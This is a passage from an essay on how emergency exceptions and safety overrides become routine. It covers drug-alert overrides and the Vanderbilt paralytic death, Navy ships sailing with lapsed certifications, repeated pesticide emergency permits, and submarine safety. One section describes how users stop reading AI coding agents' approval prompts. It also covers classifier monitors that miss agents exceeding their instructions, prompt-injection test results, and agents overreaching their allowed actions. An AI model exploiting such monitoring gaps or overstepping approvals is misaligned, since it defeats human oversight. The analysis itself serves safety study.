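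A high override rate does not prove carelessness. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that overrides are often justified, although some have led to serious harm or death. A doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together gains nothing from seeing the same warning at every renewal. The researchers could not judge case by case whether overrides were appropriate for more than a million alerts, so they used repetition as a rough sign that an alert was uninformative.

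Until someone makes those judgments, a log in which doctors override 95 percent of alerts looks the same whether they were right every time or wrong once in 50. The power company would have the same problem if its analysts clicked "proceed" on 95 percent of the outbound actions the system stopped. It would have to pull a random sample and have someone else decide each case again.

The timing of alerts also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Some felt no fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them, but they could then miss an important alert that appeared in the same window.

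### The override at Vanderbilt

Computerized medicine cabinets normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. A nurse whose patient is suddenly in danger may not have time to wait, so designers include an override that lets the nurse take the drug first. This is an emergency exception, much like the power company's clause.

On December 26, 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, used the override to fetch a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who had been improving after bleeding around the brain. Murphey was claustrophobic, so a doctor had ordered Versed to calm her for a scan. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, investigated after a complaint almost a year later. ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203*, a physician's commentary on the case, reprints long excerpts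 from the inspectors' report.

The order reached the cabinet at 2:47 p.m., and the pharmacy approved it two minutes later. Vaught could not find Versed under Murphey's name. At 2:59, while talking to a nurse she was training, she switched to the override, typed "VE", and took the first drug on the list. It was vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the patient conscious.

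Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not check the name on the front. She injected the drug and left. The scanning staff could see Murphey on a camera, but the image was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. After perhaps half an hour, a hospital transporter found her unresponsive. Staff restarted her heart, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen, and she died early the next morning.

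No emergency had required the override. Had no nurse come, the scanning department would have sent Murphey back and rescheduled her. The department had a full schedule that day, and its own nurses had declined to give the sedative because someone would have to monitor her. Murphey's regular nurse told them that monitoring was unnecessary and sent Vaught.

Vaught may not have needed the override to get the drug. She had searched for the brand name without realizing that she needed the generic one, midazolam, according to court documents cited in KFF Health News's *As a Nurse Faces Prison for a Deadly Error, Her Colleagues Worry*.

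Vaught told the state nursing board that overrides were part of daily practice. Vanderbilt was replacing its electronic records system, the cabinets were slow, and by her account the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around the delays. She said that nurses had used at least 20 overrides in three days of caring for Murphey, and that a nurse could not get a bag of fluids without one. Ethan Gulley, another former Vanderbilt nurse, testified for the prosecution that all the nurses had faced delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to avoid them. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that Vanderbilt has never confirmed or denied that this practice was widespread.

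If Vaught and Gulley were right, a technical fault had turned an emergency exception into the ordinary way to get medicine. Nurses needed the override even for medicine that was not urgent, so its use became routine without the hospital lowering its standard for what counted as urgent. The power company's clause could also come into routine use if the normal process for approving outside action broke down for a month.

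### The nurse and the hospital

Prosecutors treated the override as reckless. They argued that Vaught then missed or bypassed at least five warnings or pop-ups, did not notice that vecuronium is a powder while Versed is a liquid, and put a syringe through a cap marked "Warning: Paralyzing Agent". Vaught admitted the error, telling the nursing board she had been "complacent" and "distracted". In March 2022, a jury convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She lost her license and received three years of probation.

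The federal inspectors focused on the hospital. According to CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), Vanderbilt's failures had put all its patients in "immediate jeopardy". The hospital's policy listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but didn't say how, or how often, to monitor a patient who had received one. PSQH's safety analysis of the case, *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, adds that the hospital required no specific precautions before a nurse removed such a drug by override.

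Vanderbilt also did not report the error to regulators, although the law required it to, and it told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. A state investigator testified that health officials thought the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the officials did not penalize it.

The case against Vaught is strongest on what she did after opening the cabinet. Routine use of overrides explains why she did not hesitate to use another, but not why she never read the name on the vial, a check that did not depend on the cabinet working. ICD10monitor's *Experts Pile on the Case of Convicted Nurse* makes a related argument about "just culture", the principle that organizations should not punish honest mistakes. It argues that the principle protects only people who have made a minimal effort not to bypass the safeguards.

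But Vanderbilt had allowed one distracted nurse to get a paralytic by typing two letters. Lorie Brown, a past president of the American Association of Nurse Attorneys, told KFF Health News that no override should release that drug. Michael Cohen, president emeritus of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, agreed that it had been too easy to get. Punishing Vaught did not make the drug harder to get, and the hospital's silence kept others from learning from the error until an anonymous tip reached regulators. An emergency clause that requires a truthful account afterwards has the same weakness if the people who write the accounts, or the organization that receives them, have strong reasons to hide a mistake.

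CMS accepted Vanderbilt's plan of correction in November 2018. The hospital revised its rules on monitoring and moving patients and required training for nurses. For the next three months, its chief nursing officers would oversee a weekly check of five randomly chosen patient records from each unit. Random checks are a good way to see what staff actually do, but three months of them, like one of Rasmussen's safety campaigns, may have no lasting effect.

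### Cutting down the warnings

Makers of medicine cabinets responded to Murphey's death by changing the search function so that hospitals can require nurses to type up to five letters during an override. A third letter would have been enough to distinguish Versed from vecuronium, but two years after Murphey's death, another nurse used an override to look for Versed and took verapamil, which starts with the same three letters. That patient survived. By 2022, not all hospitals had adopted the five-letter search.

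The change makes a particular mistake harder and leaves the override available for emergencies. It works because it doesn't depend on a tired person paying more attention to another warning.

Hospitals have also tried to reduce the number of alarms. *Hospitals put on notice* reported that, from January 2014, the Joint Commission required them to make alarm safety a priority and identify which alarms mattered most. For the patient with 300 alarms a day, three of which matter, removing nine tenths of the useless ones would leave about 33 and raise the share that matters from 1 percent to about 9 percent. A nurse could realistically answer 33 alarms, although most would still be false. But whoever chooses which alarms to remove may remove one that would have saved a patient.

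There is limited evidence on how well remedies for ignored alerts work. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which override rates fell after a hospital turned off irrelevant alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of work on drug errors, describes three other approaches: ranking alerts by severity, requiring a written reason to override the most serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a doctor is likely to ignore. Single-site studies have shown that each of these is feasible, but neither feasibility nor a lower override rate is enough to show that fewer patients come to harm.

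Hiding alerts because doctors ignore them is especially suspect. If a doctor ignores a type of alert out of fatigue, software that learns from the doctor's behavior will treat that as a preference and hide those alerts permanently.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

An AI coding agent writes software by editing files, running commands and fetching web pages on a programmer's computer. A wrong command can delete a database or send a password to a stranger, so many agents ask the user to approve or reject a step before they take it. A user who approves without reading has in effect overridden the prompt.

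Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of permission prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). By August it put the figure at 97 percent (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) examined one week of sessions with Amazon's agent, Kiro. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8 percent of its actions, and users approved 97.1 percent of the requests.

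These rates are as ambiguous as the override rates for drug alerts, because most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless. Anthropic therefore tested whether people would reject a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

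The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real programmers may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it wanted to replace the prompts. Even so, the testers missed 95 percent of dangerous commands late in a session, so real users could do much better and still miss most of them. The decline within a session also adds to the hospital findings, because Ancker and colleagues only compared one month with the next. They saw no decline, but would have missed any that happened within an afternoon and wore off overnight.

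*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt gave users too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

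Users reject more requests when they have something worth judging. They reject 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but the gap still suggests that the power company should ask its duty officer to approve a plan, such as disabling one named server for one hour, instead of a series of commands.

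### From one approval to standing permission

Programmers who tire of prompts can turn them off. In June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which allows almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. The equivalent figure for Kiro was 13.4 percent.

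Clicking "don't ask again" turns an override into a waiver, because it approves every later request of the same kind. Like the shuttle's waivers, this approval has no expiry date. A programmer may click the button during a harmless experiment, and the approval may still apply months later, when the agent can reach a company's live systems.

Experienced users also turn on automatic approval more often. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Anthropic interpreted this as a "steady accumulation of trust", according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study. The company added that some users may have been changing a default that never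 suited them. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny of an agent's actions depended on time pressure as well as on the importance of the task and the risk of the action. They caution against taking approvals as a sign of trust, and recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since the user may just be tired.

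Asking people to write their own rules in advance may not help either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Salerno and colleagues report that participants' rules blocked fewer actions that went too far than either case-by-case approval or automated review did. In most cases where the agent went too far, a person had explicitly approved the action.

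### What replaced the prompts

One substitute for prompts is a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where the agent can work without asking because its commands cannot reach anything outside. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut prompts by 84 percent, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A sandbox protects the user only if somebody has set its boundaries correctly, and agents often need to reach outside it to be useful.

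The newer substitute for human approval is a second AI model that reviews the first one's actions. In Anthropic's version, called "auto mode", a classifier checks most actions that could do damage, such as shell commands and changes outside the project folder. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

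In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89 percent of them, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they added little as a second check. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, the classifier missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

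Those misses resemble what Vaughan described. In most of the ones Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but had wrongly counted something earlier in the session as permission, such as a vague request or the user's approval of a similar action. Anthropic commented that "one approval isn't a pattern". An automated reviewer does not get tired after 50 prompts, but it can still wrongly treat approval of one action as permission for another.

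On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In November, Amazon introduced a similar reviewer for Kiro, which users have to turn on. OpenAI's Codex can also pass approval requests to a separate reviewing agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

Anthropic openly presented its new default as a revision of the old rule. Barkett and colleagues' test of whether a revision follows safety information or competition gives a mixed result here. Anthropic had measured how poorly people reviewed prompts, which is safety information, but it also advertised that auto mode users at business customers completed about 25 percent more code changes.

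The standard of comparison had also changed. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and recommended it mainly to people who would otherwise skip the checks. In August, it justified the new default by comparing auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, although it still advised people to review risky changes to live systems themselves. Dropping the original standard, a person who reads each request, does little harm if hardly anyone ever met it, and the data suggest that this is roughly what happened. But an organization could defend almost any change by comparing it with whatever its staff had slipped into doing.

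### Rehberger's warning and the reply

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in December 2025 that AI companies were already normalizing deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) summarizes and endorses his argument. AI models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads (prompt injection). Companies still let models act on such material with less and less human checking, because it usually goes well. Rehberger thinks they are mistaking "the absence of a successful attack" for security.

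The same inference misled NASA's managers. Measurements from 2026 support part of Rehberger's case, since users did drop the checks and companies then changed the defaults. But the companies have also tested their defenses with simulated attacks rather than waiting for real ones. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with Codex's automated review, succeeded 5.8 percent of the time.

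Finding no successes in 720 deliberate attacks is much better evidence than a year without a known incident. But the test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and runs of the same scenario are likely to turn out alike, so the evidence is weaker than 720 independent trials would be. If the test amounted to 72 independent trials, the cautious bound used earlier for the shuttle would still allow a success rate of about 4 percent. The attacks were also designed against an older Claude model, and a real attacker would adapt to the current one. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect some attackers to induce approval fatigue in human reviewers on purpose, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

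Anthropic's study of its users suggests a different reply to Rehberger. Experienced users approved more actions automatically, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. On this reading, they were still supervising, but had moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong, as people often do with a competent colleague.

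That is a sensible way to supervise an agent that edits files, since the programmer can usually undo a bad edit. It is less suitable for actions that take effect immediately and cannot be reversed, such as deleting a database or, in the power company's case, shutting down a clinic's server. The interruption figures also do not record why people stepped in, and many may have been correcting the agent's approach rather than preventing harm.

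Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. Anthropic promotes auto mode for work that runs for hours without supervision. The self-driving company Nuro uses it for research agents that work overnight and deliver results for review in the morning.

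## Temporary permissions renewed year after year: warships and pesticides

Time limits on permissions did less than one might expect in the US Navy and in European pesticide regulation, because officials could grant the same permission again. The shuttle's waivers and the coding agents' standing approvals had no end date, but Navy crews had to requalify on a schedule and needed a written plan if they missed a date. An emergency pesticide permit in the European Union (EU) lasts at most 120 days.

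### Sailing with expired certifications

A warship's crew must show that it can navigate, control damage, fight other ships and so on. Navy assessors test the crew in each area and certify it for a limited time. A ship based in the United States follows a 36-month cycle in which it goes into the shipyard, loses all its certifications, earns them back through training, and then deploys.

The Navy counted its ships based in Japan as ready for missions whenever they were not in major maintenance. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), testimony from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared the planned schedules of cruisers and destroyers. Those based in the United States had 26 percent of their time set aside for training, while those based in Japan had none, with 67 percent for deployment and 33 percent for maintenance. The crews in Japan trained during missions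 or in the gaps between them, which Navy staff called "train on the margins".

Crews that fit training into gaps in their schedule will sometimes miss a certification date. If a crew could not quickly renew a lapsed certification, the ship produced a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan, which set out why the certification had lapsed, what the risks were, how the captain would reduce them, and when the crew would requalify. Headquarters was then supposed to make an informed decision about using the ship. According to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), such lapses "should be rare", but by 2017 nearly every ship in Japan had at least one, each with its own plan.

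GAO found that 7 percent of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan were expired in January 2015. By June 2017, 37 percent were expired, and over two thirds of those had been expired for at least five months. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare.

The plans had become a formality. Almost all of them listed too little time for training as the cause and a later training date as the remedy. Moving a crew's training from March to June would help only if someone set aside time for it in June. The U.S. Navy also found that no independent organization was checking that certification standards were maintained.

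Missions kept coming, so nobody kept June free. The Navy had shrunk from 333 ships in 1998 to 277, but still kept about 100 deployed. In the western Pacific, demand rose sharply after 2015, partly for ships that could shoot down ballistic missiles. The cruisers and destroyers there averaged 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016. The regional command, Seventh Fleet, held no scheduling conferences after November 2016 and did not rank its missions, so it treated every one as a priority.

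Seventh Fleet's commander had to fill the missions and, in effect, also decided whether uncertified ships could sail. The shuttle program had the same conflict when it waived its own requirements. The ships had performed well until the accidents of 2017, and the Navy's reviewers concluded that this record had reinforced headquarters' trust in its past decisions. The shuttle's record had given similar false assurance. The Department of the Navy (2018) told Congress that leaders had gradually accepted more risk and relaxed standards to meet operational and budget demands.

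### What the lapses had to do with the collisions

On June 17, 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship at night in a busy sea lane, killing seven sailors. On August 21, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. GAO found that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the McCain lacked six of ten, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017). The Navy objected to the findings.

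The Navy's review blamed the collisions mainly on poor seamanship rather than on the expired certifications. The Fitzgerald's lookouts and officers failed to tell two nearby ships apart, and the team tracking traffic from inside the ship did not know the container ship was there. On the McCain, the captain ordered the crew to split steering and speed control between two stations. The crew accidentally moved the steering to the other station as well, and then thought the steering had failed.

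The review did connect the accidents to the lapses. It found that ships had gone to sea unready to operate safely because of decisions at headquarters. It also found that none of the four ships in that year's accidents, which included another collision and a grounding, had a current surface warfare certification. The exercises for that certification require the bridge and the tracking team to work together, which they had failed to do. The certifications had expired nine to 17 months earlier, too long ago for the exercises to help.

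The lapses made the ships less ready, but requalifying on time might not have saved the 17 sailors. Assessors tested the Fitzgerald's navigation in February 2017 and recorded communication problems in most of the exercises, but they did not mention the pattern in their summary. Crews could not rehearse a loss of steering control in the Navy's shore-based simulators, so a fully certified crew on the McCain might have been just as confused.

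### What the Navy changed

In October 2017, the Navy canceled every mitigation plan. It then inspected its 18 ships in Japan and kept three in port for more training and maintenance, according to the U.S. Navy's *Readiness Reform Oversight Committee* (2019). A new group in Japan took over certifying ships there, and operating outside the rules now required notice to a four-star fleet commander. GAO found that a ship needed several high-level approvals to sail uncertified.

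Pendleton (2018) testified in *Navy and Marine Corps* that the share of expired certifications on cruisers and destroyers in Japan fell from 41 percent in September 2017 to 9 percent in November 2018, and to under 3 percent on ships in operation. It is hard to say how much of the drop came from stricter approvals, because the Navy also sent more trainers. Stars and Stripes (2018) reported that Pendleton credited the trainers. Without them, stricter approvals would probably have left more ships in port.

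The Navy remained short of people and time. Sailors on two ships in Japan told Pendleton's team that they were working 100-hour weeks, and the Navy had finished only 30 percent of its ship maintenance on time since 2012. After the collisions, the Navy introduced a fatigue policy. Every ship reported following it, but the Navy heard informally that compliance was uneven. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) found that only 14 percent of officers were getting enough sleep. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023) reported that by September 2023 the Navy had carried out four of GAO's eight recommendations on fatigue, and that many ships were still short of crew.

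So the Navy stopped abusing the exception, at least for the first year, but did not remove the pressure that had led to the abuse. Its success with certifications depended on senior officers continuing to watch them. Ships' reports that their crews are rested could become as meaningless as the old mitigation plans.

### Emergency permits for pesticides

Pesticide law has a similar exception for when a pest threatens a crop and no authorized product will stop it. Article 53 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) lets an EU country allow an unauthorized pesticide for up to 120 days. The circumstances must be special, the use must be limited and controlled, and the country must face "a danger which cannot be contained by any other reasonable means". The country must immediately inform the other members and the European Commission.

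Farmers sow sugar beet once a year, and the insecticide is already on the seed when it goes into the ground, so a permit limited to 120 days covers the whole crop if it covers the sowing season. A country that grants one every spring has in practice allowed the pesticide continuously, although each permit expires on time.

Much of the argument over Article 53 has concerned neonicotinoids, insecticides that spread through the whole plant and can harm bees. The EU banned outdoor use of three of them in 2018, but eleven countries granted emergency permits for neonicotinoids on sugar beet in 2020 and 2021. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed these permits and found all 17 justified, either because farmers had no alternative or because pests might become resistant to the alternatives (Lythgo and Gardi, 2021, *Information session to present the work done by EFSA*).

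EFSA's finding is good evidence that these governments were not simply inventing emergencies. But EFSA judged each permit individually, and a series of justified permits can still add up to something the law was not meant to allow. Vaughan found the same pattern in NASA's O-ring decisions.

The regulation does let the Commission review a series of permits and propose a decision on whether a country may repeat them. In February 2020 it barred Lithuania and Romania from repeating some of theirs. Other EU bodies thought the controls were too weak. The European Parliament expressed concern about the steadily increasing use of emergency permits and about cases of misuse. Mattioli argues in *Member States' Discretion in Emergency Pesticide Authorisations* that the national authorities lack safeguards for their independence and often give in to industry pressure.

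The United States has a comparable exception in Section 18 of its pesticide law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can let a state or federal agency approve a limited use of a pesticide that is not registered for that purpose, usually for up to a year. Repeats are common enough to have their own procedure, which often lets a state renew in the second and third years by certifying that the emergency continues, without making the whole case again.

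In 2019, the EPA allowed emergency use of the insecticide sulfoxaflor on cotton or sorghum in 11 states. Ten of them had received such approval for at least four years in a row, and five for at least six. That July, the EPA registered sulfoxaflor for both crops, so these uses no longer needed emergency approval.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Measures and Management Controls Needed to Improve EPA's Emergency Pesticide Exemption Process* (2018) found that EPA had no measures of how its emergency exemptions affected human health or the environment. The agency could therefore renew an exemption year after year without finding out whether earlier ones had done harm. EPA agreed with four of the report's eight recommendations, and five remained unresolved when it was published.

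### The European court's ruling

Two campaign groups and a beekeeper challenged six Belgian permits for neonicotinoids, most prominently on sugar beet. The Belgian court hearing the case asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, about the limits of Article 53, which lets a country bypass the normal authorization procedure. On January 19, 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *Pesticide Action Network Europe and Others v État belge* that a country could not use Article 53 to allow seeds treated with a product when the EU had expressly banned such seeds.

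The trade site AgroPages reported that the ruling would end about half of all emergency permits for banned pesticides. Within days, France dropped its plan to allow treated beet seed again that spring. In February, officials from 24 of the 27 member countries met the Commission to discuss what the ruling meant for their permits, according to the European Commission's *Informal Technical Meeting on emergency authorisations* (2023). Pesticide Action Network Europe, one of the groups that had brought the case, later complained in *EU Court of Justice ruling C-162/21 on emergency authorisations not implemented* that governments were not applying the ruling. The group also objected to the Commission's 2021 guidance, which it said had made more room for permits for banned pesticides.

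The ruling made every permit for banned seeds illegal, even a first one, but a country could still renew other permits. The judges did not settle whether a pest that returns every year can be an emergency. Epstein, Chapron and Verheggen (2022), in *What is an emergency?*, had pointed out that how a government defines the word can be controversial and highly consequential. If an emergency has to be unexpected, most of the sugar beet permits look doubtful after the first year or two, but if it only has to be serious and hard to control by other means, the same pest could qualify every year.

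### Britain's numerical trigger

Britain had left the EU by then and was not bound by the ruling. Four days after it, the British government approved Cruiser SB for sugar beet for the third year running. Cruiser SB is a neonicotinoid seed coating that kills the aphids carrying a group of viruses known as virus yellows. The government had supported the 2018 ban, and in October that year it refused emergency permits for two neonicotinoid products (UK government, *Statement on the decision to refuse applications to use neonicotinoid products*, 2018). It then approved Cruiser SB for 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

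Britain added a safeguard that the power company's emergency clause lacks. Before sowing, the research institute Rothamsted predicted what share of the national beet crop would catch the virus. Each permit to sow treated seed took effect only if the prediction reached the government's fixed threshold.

| Season | Threshold | Forecast | Use allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9% | 8.4% | No |
| 2022 | 19% | 69% | Yes |
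| 2023 | 63% | 67.5% | Yes |
| 2024 | 65% | 83% | Yes |

The trigger kept treated seed out of the fields in 2021. The government raised the threshold every year, whereas the power company's idea of a severe attack loosened over time. The forecast also came from scientists outside the industry that wanted the seed.

Raising the threshold made no difference, however, because the 2021 forecast was below all four thresholds and the other three forecasts were above all of them.

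The forecast also could not show whether high virus levels were still exceptional. If winters that met the trigger came only once in ten years on average, and one year's weather did not affect the next, the chance of at least three in four years would be about 1 in 270. Mild winters may come in clusters, so the true chance is probably higher, but it seems more likely that the trigger was detecting a common condition. Anyone who sets a threshold like this can first check it against past records. If the power company found that attacks had reached 400 machines in nine of the last 12 months, a threshold of 400 would not limit the clause to emergencies.

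The threshold was also based only on the danger to the beet crop. It left out the danger to bees, which would be no smaller in a bad virus year. A trigger based on how many of the power company's machines are infected would similarly leave out how many patients depend on a clinic's server that the AI might shut down.

### The 2025 refusal

In January 2025, the government refused a permit for the first time in five years. British Sugar, which processes the crop, and the growers' organization NFU Sugar had applied for it, again proposing to use Cruiser SB only if the forecast passed a threshold, according to AA Farmer's *Meeting needed after emergency pesticide authorisation refusal*. Farmers Weekly's *Defra denies request for neonics use on sugar beet* reports that the environment department, Defra, cited "clear and abundant" evidence that neonicotinoids can be toxic to bees and other pollinators.

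Evidence of harm to bees had already been the reason for the ban in 2018, according to Defra's *Statement of reasons for the decision on the application for emergency authorisation* (2025). Defra's chief scientist, Gideon Henderson, wrote that his advice had many similarities to the advice he had given a year earlier, before the government granted an authorisation (Henderson (2025), in *Defra's Chief Scientific Adviser's advice on use of Cruiser SB*). The main change was that Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024.

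There was also some new information. Henderson had more measurements from fields sown with treated seed in 2022, and knew how many farmers had used it over three years. HSE (2025), the safety regulator's assessment, added river monitoring data and took account of a changed hazard classification for the chemical. The regulator reused its earlier risk assessments where they were still valid, but put them on a green background and its new analysis on orange so that readers could see what it had reconsidered. More renewal forms should do this, because it takes little effort and would have shown that only the date had changed in a Navy mitigation plan.

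Britain's environmental watchdog, the Office for Environmental Protection, investigated whether Defra had followed environmental law when it approved the 2023 and 2024 permits. Defra is to update its assessment process as a result (OEP's *Assessment process for emergency authorisations of pesticides to be updated*), but farmers had already sown the seed by then. A review that takes longer than a season can only improve later decisions.

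### When the need is real

Farmers and naval commanders can reasonably reply that they kept using the exception because the ordinary rule did not fit their circumstances, and that the blame belongs to whoever wrote the rule or set the budget. Virus yellows can destroy more than half of a beet crop. The missions in the Pacific were real, and the Navy's reviewers described a fleet too small for its work.

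There is evidence that the pesticide problem goes well beyond neonicotinoids. Manufacturers often find it unprofitable to seek approval for a small crop, so growers of carrots or herbs may have no authorized product for a particular pest. The EU's Minor Uses Coordination Facility compared its list of these unmet needs with the emergency permits that countries granted from 2017 to 2019. The permits covered 70 of the 100 most urgent needs. Refusing them all would have ended the exceptions but left many growers without protection.

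The reply is right about the need, but the need does not justify endless renewals. The Navy's renewals helped hide the shortage. The mitigation plans made ships look available when their crews were not certified, and headquarters generally did not ask for more ships from elsewhere. If the commander had refused to send uncertified ships, Washington would have seen from the missing missions how large the shortage was.

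It is harder to tell whether the pesticide permits had a similar effect. They may have reduced the pressure to breed virus-resistant beet, or kept growers in business while breeders worked on it.

A government could instead change the rule and openly allow the pesticide every year under strict conditions. Opponents could then challenge one decision rather than a new permit every spring. But annual permits are easier to stop than a permanent rule. Britain ended the use of Cruiser SB by declining one application, without repealing anything.

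US pesticide rules try to keep that advantage while making emergency exemptions harder to renew indefinitely. After three years of emergency use, or five for some minor crops, EPA presumes that the applicant is not making reasonable progress toward ordinary registration unless someone has submitted a complete application for it. To renew, the applicant must therefore show that the pest is still there and that someone is working to make the exemption unnecessary. Aviation's fixed repair deadlines put similar pressure on airlines to fix a fault rather than keep flying with it.

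However, progress toward registration also brings the use closer to becoming permanent, as happened with sulfoxaflor. That is reasonable if the pesticide turns out to be safe enough. Where the restriction is sound, the work has to go into meeting the need without the exception, and that takes resources. The Navy committed trainers and kept three ships in port. If the power company stops renewing its emergency clause after a year of weekly use, it will need enough staff to clean up infected machines by hand.

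## The US Navy's submarine safety program

The Navy let destroyers sail for months with expired certifications, but it has been much stricter with its submarines. It created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, in response to a single accident. The program certifies that a submarine can keep water out and can resurface if it floods.

### The loss of USS Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows exactly what happened, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the flooding. Salt water short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the boat lost propulsion. The crew tried to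 blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air pipes probably froze and blocked the flow.

The Navy had evidence that some of the joints were bad. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the testing did not delay the ship. They found 14 percent substandard. The boat went to sea with about 2,850 joints untested. If the sample was representative, more than 400 of the 3,000 joints were substandard.

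Volunteer researchers writing for the U.S. Naval Institute studied inquiry records that the Navy began releasing in 2020 because of a lawsuit. They mainly blame the Navy's failure to appreciate the danger of nearly doubling the maximum depth, from 700 feet on earlier boats to 1,300. The Independent reported that the emergency ballast system came from an older design and that nobody had tested it at those depths. This fits the Navy's account, because water pressure rises in proportion to depth, so every joint had to withstand nearly twice as much.

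### What the program covers

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking and issued its certification criterion that December. Over the next 11 years it changed the criterion 37 times, then gathered the requirements into a manual.

SUBSAFE covers only the structures, systems and components that keep water out or help the boat recover from flooding. The Navy marks them on diagrams in "boundary books" for each class of submarine. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE is not responsible for whether the boat completes its mission. The narrow scope makes strict rules easier to maintain. If the Navy applied the same rules to equipment unrelated to flooding, such as galley ovens, it would probably soon need many waivers.

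### Certification from evidence

The Navy certifies a submarine's design, materials, fabrication and testing using what it calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records, test results and signed work forms. Sullivan explained that without this evidence the Navy will not certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done."

NASA (2002) compares the submarine program with its own and describes how auditors check this evidence. Before a boat returns to sea from a major overhaul, they sample the work broadly and then trace at least three critical components in depth. For a valve, they might ask who installed it, who inspected the work, whether both people were properly trained, where the metal came from, and where the test data for that batch are. Auditors also visit every organization that does SUBSAFE work, including headquarters, to examine its procedures.

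A boat must maintain its certification after it enters service. Anyone who opens up a certified system must document the work, and the people who authorize, perform and certify the work must sign for it. The hull and critical equipment also need periodic inspections and tests. If a boat misses one, the Navy can forbid it to submerge unless headquarters approves a waiver.

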